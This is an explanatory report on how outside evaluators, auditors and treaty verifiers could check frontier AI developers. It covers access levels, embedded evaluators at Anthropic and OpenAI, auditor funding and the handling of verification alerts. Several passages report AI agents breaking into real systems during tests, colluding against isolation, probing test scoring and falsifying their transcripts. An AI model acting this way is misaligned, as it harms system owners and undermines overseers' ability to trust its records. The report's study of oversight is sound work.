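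- AL1, "best practice": the evaluator can send prompts and read answers, and gets minimal information about the model.
- AL2, "the state of the art": the evaluator also sees some internal values, such as the probability of each candidate token, and gets substantial documentation.
- AL3, "more innovative" processes: the evaluator has full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information about it.

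Evaluators also get different amounts of time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas some evaluators get more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer and deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Such access also reveals more about how the model is built. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from token probabilities alone.

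The two scales are easy to confuse because AL3 sounds like AAL-3. An evaluator could study every weight of the approved model at AL3 without knowing that a second model is training on the next rack, and so could offer very little assurance about the company.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and consulted 39 experts. They adopt the same three access levels but also ask what an attacker could do with each kind of access. Their matrix rates most combinations of access type and security risk as low, medium or high. For example, read access to a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and of accidental exposure. Sending prompts carries a medium risk of theft, since an attacker could train a copy on the answers, and a high risk that someone finds ways around the safeguards.

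Their list of what evaluators may need includes computing infrastructure, meaning the server and network design and the power and cooling specifications. An outsider needs much of this information to check how a cluster was used. Hurel and colleagues link it to six risks, including theft of the model and reconstruction of its capabilities, so a compute auditor needs security controls even if they never see the model's weights.

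One of their examples shows why developers worry about giving outsiders access. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's machines and have evaluators work there, but it is little evidence about the risk from evaluators who never receive a copy.

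The RUSI ratings are indicative judgements, and Google supported the project. The framework leaves out regulators and law enforcement. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would need a separate version of the framework, and so would foreign inspectors, whom the developer would have to treat as possible spies.

### What laws and promises require

Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act let the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

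Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to secure both the model, including its weights, and its physical infrastructure. These developers must also document how much computation the training took. That figure comes from the developer, and the Commission would need evidence from the chips to check it.

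Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. The requirement for outside evaluation depends on finding qualified evaluators, which gives a reluctant company some room to avoid it. Brundage and colleagues add that, when they wrote, Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed.

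President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company commits to technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other systems. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could satisfy it with an auditor who never asks how the chips were used. Because the auditor's reports go to the board committee, the accord gives outsiders little information unless a company chooses to publish them.

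### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic began doing so on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

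Those exceptions would make it harder to check compute. An evaluator needs the architecture to work out how many FLOP a declared job should have taken, and customers' prompts to re-run a sample of the answers. Evaluators may still get some architectural details. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The prompts could stay in an auditing environment that releases only the result of the check.

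Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only evaluator at the highest of three tiers. At the lowest tier, where the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle tier see more than those at the lowest and may publish without approval, subject to redactions similar to METR's.

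METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it received this access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research and development in the company's February 2026 report. Because Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix explaining how the two differed. By early November, METR had also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

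OpenAI announced its own first phase on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four outside organisations. Each has a defined project:

- Apollo Research looks for models that covertly undermine their own oversight. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
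- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests over six weeks on site, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Depending on the project, assessors may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents this as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. In September, Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects and the choice of partners but argues that the projects fall short of that pledge.

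The criticism seems right, and it matters for verification because an assessor whose access covers one declared training run is badly placed to notice an undeclared one. Short, narrow projects can still find real faults. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system in three weeks. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it was not allowed to examine.

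METR's work at Anthropic resembles AAL-2, with access that in places approaches AAL-3. Even an embedded evaluator depends on what the company's own systems display. If a dashboard shows ten thousand chips serving customers, the evaluator needs a meter, a tap or a signed report from the chips to know whether that is true. An embedded evaluator is more likely than a verifier who relies on hardware to hear from an engineer that something is odd. The two kinds of evidence would be most useful together, since the verifier could use the engineer's remark to choose which chips to examine.

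### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But regulators send those examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and OpenAI picked its own assessors.

When the developer pays, money is available at once and the number of auditors can grow with demand. But auditors may compete to please the client, and Brundage and colleagues point to rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still want next year's contract.

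Other professions flag a conflict when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers and charged them all the same would need at least seven clients to stay within the 15% limit and ten to stay within the 10% limit. There may not be that many frontier developers. A higher limit would be easier to meet but would protect independence less.

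Evaluators funded by donations don't have to charge the companies they check. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no payment for this work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for using their models. METR still needs the companies' permission to return, and donations may not pay for many more evaluators. In January, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. At those sizes, six people at one company would be 12% to 29% of METR's staff and 30% to 40% of Apollo's.

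Large consultancies have more staff but also more business ties. Anthropic also works with Faculty, part of Accenture, as an evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators of frontier models include financial independence, and it is hard to see how a partner on that scale meets that requirement.

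Insurers could pay the auditors instead of the developer, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. This suits accidents and data theft better than treaty violations, because a secret training run may never lead to an insurance claim. An industry-wide levy, paid into a fund that a regulator or independent body manages, would do more to separate the auditor's income from the developer's approval. The same body could assign the auditors. The levy would need a law or an industry agreement, and whoever controlled the fund could reward findings that suited them. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work, but AAL-3 in their scheme requires that the money come from someone other than the audited company.

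They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They would still let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks, as long as someone else leads the audit, because strict rules would exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models.

### Security clearance and liability

At AAL-4, auditors may need security clearances to see intelligence about, for example, attempts to steal weights. Clearances would also help a national regulator compare a developer's declared sites with what the government knows about hidden ones. But requiring clearances lets the government decide who may audit, and a cleared auditor may be unable to explain a conclusion in public.

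Clearances help even less between rival states, since neither would clear the other's inspectors. Ordinary law is also an obstacle. China requires companies to store "important data" locally and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad, and American export rules may restrict what foreign nationals can see. A treaty would have to create exceptions to both, or limit foreign inspectors to using equipment that releases only agreed answers.

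Auditors can also do harm by leaking a secret or by approving a company that is cheating. Contracts can make an auditor liable for a leak, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not compensate a developer for a stolen frontier model. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer technical limits on what an auditor can take away.

Too little liability for wrong conclusions rewards careless work, while too much would drive small evaluators out or make them hedge excessively. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They also suggest having lead auditors personally sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. When a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, and an independent body should settle disputes over whether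 the refusal was fair.

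## Investigating and settling alerts

An alert doesn't show what caused it. A hash may fail to match because the developer cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A cheater may blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident American assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning.

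### Innocent and guilty explanations

| Alert | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | What helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A disk failed, or staff overlooked a storage server | The developer destroyed evidence | Backups, and whether the gaps fall at random |
| Failed hash | The stored file is damaged | The developer changed the record after committing to it | Whether a backup gives the right hash |
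| Re-run that does not match | The log gives the wrong batch size or software version | Another model wrote the answer, or the log leaves out a request | Another re-run with corrected settings |
| Disagreement between checking machines | One machine has a bug or a faulty part | One side is blocking a verdict or leaking a secret | The third party's machine |
| Unexplained compute | Jobs crashed or ran inefficiently | Secret training | Job records and memory challenges |
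| Unusual weight access | An engineer made an emergency repair | Theft | The repair ticket and the machine's outgoing traffic |

Under Cankaya's rule, missing data or a failed hash counts as an outright failure. This is strict, but the prover controls the storage and can keep backups. Any tolerance would also be easy to exploit. If an agreement allowed the loss of 0.1% of records, a developer with 0.1% false records could delete exactly those and claim they were lost.

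Honest organisations sometimes lose track of data, though. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident. An outsider with only the July disclosure could not have told whether the omission was an oversight or concealment. If Anthropic had committed to a list of all transcripts in advance, the list would at least have revealed that the search was incomplete.

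Memory errors caused by cosmic rays are unlikely to explain an alert. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, which found up to one and up to thirty random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Re-running 3,000 of the developer's records takes one chip less than three hours. Even at the higher rate, and counting the chip as ten devices, the chance of an error during the re-runs is about one in a million. A developer that blames cosmic rays twice in a year is probably either mistaken about the cause or lying. Mistakes in software and record-keeping are more plausible causes.

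### How much one alert proves

Suppose the regulator checks 3,000 random records each month. Before checking, it believes that there is a 1% chance the developer is cheating and that a cheater would falsify 0.1% of the records. A false record always fails the check, but an accurate one sometimes fails too. In 10,000 such months, the developer would cheat in 100 and be honest in 9,900.

| | One false alarm per 1,000 checks | One false alarm per million checks |
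|---|---|---|
| Honest months with at least one alert | About 9,408 of 9,900 (95%) | About 30 of 9,900 (0.3%) |
| Cheating months with at least one alert | Almost all of 100 | About 95 of 100 |
| Chance of cheating, given an alert | About 1% | About 76% |

The last row shows the share of months with an alert in which there was cheating. In the right-hand column, this is 95 / (95 + 30) = 76%. In the left-hand column, the regulator learns almost nothing from an alert, because alerts are nearly as common in honest months as in cheating ones.

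The number of alerts provides a little more information. At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, a month without cheating averages three alerts and a month with cheating averages six. Seven or more alerts would occur in about 3% of months without cheating and 39% of months with it. That many alerts would raise the estimated chance of cheating from 1% to about 11%, which is a good reason to investigate but a weak basis for an accusation.

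Repeating the failed checks is much more useful. If false alarms occur at random in one check per 1,000, an accurate record has a one-in-a-million chance of failing twice. Re-running three failed records takes almost no extra work and lets the regulator use the right-hand column of the table instead of the left-hand one. A verifier that accuses the prover before repeating the checks will nearly always be wrong.

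This calculation holds only if the second check is independent of the first. A bug in the checking software would make the same record fail each time, so the second check should use different chips and different software. Even then, if the record itself is wrong, such as when the developer's log gives the wrong batch size, an accurate answer will fail on every machine. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause of this kind, the chance of cheating after a second failed check is less than 4%, not 76%, so the verifier still needs an explanation from the developer before it can conclude anything.

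Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system before they rely on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The tests would also make excuses easier to judge, because the verifier could compare how often the developer blames a fault with how often that fault occurred in testing.

### Doubt in arms control

Nuclear treaties offer several ways to handle an ambiguous finding. Under the Additional Protocol, which most states have added to their safeguards agreements with the IAEA, the agency must let a state clarify a "question" or an "inconsistency" in its declaration before drawing a conclusion. Normally it also does so before asking to visit the site, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Baker and colleagues note that for some ambiguous findings, the agency has a facility's whole stock of nuclear material recounted, which is slow and expensive.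 If the agency's board finds that a state has not complied, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

The nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, sets short deadlines. A state has 48 hours to answer another state's request for clarification. If a state asks for an on-site inspection, a council of 51 states has 96 hours to decide, and approval requires at least 30 votes. If the request is frivolous or abusive, the council can make the state that filed it pay the costs and can suspend its right to request more inspections.

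New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, left disputes to a Bilateral Consultative Commission that met in private. Baker and colleagues cite arms control researchers who consider such permanent commissions valuable because experts who meet regularly can clear up technical misunderstandings early. But a two-country commission cannot work if one side stays away. Russia postponed a commission meeting in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026) writes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that this removed the last binding transparency framework for the two countries' strategic forces.

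Many agreements have no such machinery. AMC Insights calculates that nearly 40% of arms-control agreements operate without any oversight.

### From a mismatch to a consequence

Cankaya wants a procedure that reliably attributes each alert to either error or malice. Baker and colleagues list escalating responses, but the list doesn't specify who makes each decision. An agreement could combine these responses with the nuclear precedents in a six-step procedure. The deadlines are illustrative.

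| Step | Who decides | What the verifier learns | Deadline | If the prover refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic repeat | Software, by a fixed rule | Whether the record failed again | 1 day | The check counts as failed |
| Technical explanation | The verifier's technical staff | Corrected settings and a description of the fault | 3 days | The alert counts as unexplained |
| Wider sample | The verifier, up to an agreed number of records | More pass-or-fail answers, by machine and hour | 4 days | Breach of procedure |
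| Joint examination on site | A regulator; between states, the verifier within a yearly quota | An agreed report and whatever the examiners remember | 7 days | Breach of procedure, and a pause for the machines concerned |
| Ruling | A regulator, subject to appeal; between states, an expert panel on the facts | The finding and its reasons, without secrets | 5 days | The panel rules without the missing evidence and may assume the worst |
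| Consequence | A regulator or court; between states, the governments | Proof that the prover has complied | Set by the ruling | The next penalty on an agreed scale |

Suppose three of the developer's 3,000 records fail. Two pass an automatic re-run on different machines, but one fails again. The developer explains that a logging bug on one server recorded a batch size of 31 instead of 32. The regulator re-runs the record with 32, and the result matches to the last bit. Explanations should be testable like this one, and the developer should get only a few attempts. With unlimited attempts, it could keep trying settings until one happened to fit a false record.

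The regulator can test whether a bug on one server recorded the wrong batch sizes by checking several hundred more records from that server and several hundred from others. If it did, the records from that server should fail until someone corrects their batch sizes, while the others should pass. If records from all servers fail, but only at the busiest hours, the developer is more likely to have saved capacity by switching to a model that needs less compute. Baker and colleagues also suggest temporarily sampling more chips or data centres, or interviewing more employees. This extra work also burdens the prover, which gives it a reason to keep accurate records.

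**Joint examination.** If the wider sample does not settle the alert, specialists from both sides study the evidence on site. Baker and colleagues propose increasing access gradually. First, tests could report more than a yes or no. The prover's employees could then check its declarations, since they may already know the information. As a last resort, the verifier's staff could read the code, which would give up confidentiality.

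In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Based on Cankaya's revenue estimate, a seven-day pause would cost the developer about $700,000 for a group of 256 chips and about $27 million for its whole cluster. The pause should therefore cover only the suspicious machines where possible. It would stop a violation on those machines, but it would not prevent the use of weights already copied elsewhere.

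**Ruling.** A regulator can rule on a company's case, and the company can appeal to a court. Rival states are unlikely to accept a common court, but they might accept an expert panel that rules on narrow facts, such as whether the corrected batch size reproduces the answer, and leaves questions of intent to the governments. Some cases will remain unexplained. The agreement needs to set consequences for these too, or a cheater could commit many small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability.

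**Refusal.** Baker and colleagues point out that when a prover refuses access, the verifier can presume it is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make refusal itself a violation. The second rule is easier to defend, because a state might refuse access to protect an unrelated military secret. But persistent refusal must be penalized as heavily as the suspected violation, or a guilty prover will always refuse.

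The first five deadlines add up to 20 days. A developer that hid five percentage points of its cluster's capacity would need about 23 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The procedure could barely finish in time if the regulator checked records almost immediately. If the regulator sampled them months later, the secret run would be over before the first repeat.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

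A recent investigation shows how a joint examination might work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine its records of the attack, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what those outsiders could and could not do.

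Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had seven agreed questions to answer, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

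The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

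OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. To check the new set's completeness, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, but only a little over 90% of the activity, because parts of many transcripts were missing. A compute verifier could use the same method to compare a weight-access log with records from a network tap.

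Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out better-hidden ones. Sending hashes to an outsider would not have exposed the falsified entries, because those entries were false when first written.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. A rival state could hardly accept an examination in which the prover supplied both the evidence and the model used to analyse it.

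OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from the published report, though METR could say whether important information was missing. METR acknowledges worrying that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its editing decisions but not its main conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports wider concern that laboratories could influence reviews by controlling access and publication. Air-accident investigators, by contrast, have the legal power to demand evidence.

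The investigation was still a considerable achievement, but it took 28 days from the agreement on scope to publication, even though OpenAI cooperated and the subject was limited. A seven-day deadline for a joint examination therefore looks optimistic unless the two sides have agreed on access and prepared the data beforehand.

Outside reviewers with extensive access may still disagree with a company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A verification agreement would have to establish in advance whose interpretation of a threshold prevails.

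### Whether better detection means more disputes

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

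States would face a similar dispute over the yearly quota of joint examinations. Suppose an agreement covers 100 clusters like the developer's, each with 3,000 checks a month and one false alarm per million checks after repetition. Even if nobody cheats, about 3.6 monthly audits a year will produce an alert. If each led to an examination, a quota of three would be enough in about half of all years, and a quota of seven in about 97%. Technical explanations and wider samples should settle most alerts earlier, so states would need fewer examinations than this. Negotiators could use the calculation as a starting point, but they would still have to decide how many unexplained alerts to tolerate.

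The two governments may also draw different conclusions from the same alert, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. With one false alarm per million checks, an official who initially put the chance of cheating at 0.1% should raise that estimate to about 24% after the alert, while one who started at 10% should raise it to about 97%.

Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Improved analysis detects more violations, but also reveals more about the prover from the same data. A long series of harmless-looking answers might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The prover therefore restricts what it releases, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the prover more worried about spying.

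Opponents can use real technical problems in this way. During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban emphasised that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible in principle, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments about what size of secret training run a verifier must be able to detect, and how quickly.

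The false-alarm calculation partly supports the warning. If the regulator makes 30,000 checks a month instead of 3,000, it will almost certainly catch a developer that falsifies 0.1% of its records. But an honest developer's chance of at least one alert rises from 0.3% to 3%, and the chance that a month with an alert involved cheating falls from 76% to about 25%.

More checks can reduce disputes if the parties agree beforehand on how many alerts open one. A cheater would now produce about 30 alerts in a month, and an honest developer seldom more than one. If a dispute requires at least three alerts, an honest developer has about a one in 230,000 chance of facing one in any month, and the cheater will still almost certainly be caught. Several alerts from one faulty server would have to count as one, since they have the same cause. The higher threshold does make it easier for a developer to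 falsify only one record in 10,000, and such a developer would avoid a dispute in about 42% of months.

Daley proposes what he calls filterability to address the conflict over secrets, which statistics cannot solve. Under his proposal, the equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the prover should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown filterability works for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Filterability also cannot limit what intelligence services learn from other sources.

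Daley also proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach, a rapid process for challenges, and graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. The process must be fast because a finding made after the prover has trained and copied a model comes too late to serve as a warning. To limit arguments over hypothetical ways to cheat, the parties would agree on which attacks to test, disclose who funds the tests, have others repeat them, and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel trusted by both sides could keep dangerous details secret and release only its conclusions. If either side distrusted the panel, its findings would resolve few disputes.

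An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI verification needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones before any treaty exists. The exercises would measure what candidate systems detect, what they leak and how quickly they warn. They could also include deliberate faults, so that both sides learn what innocent mismatches look like before they have to judge a real alert.
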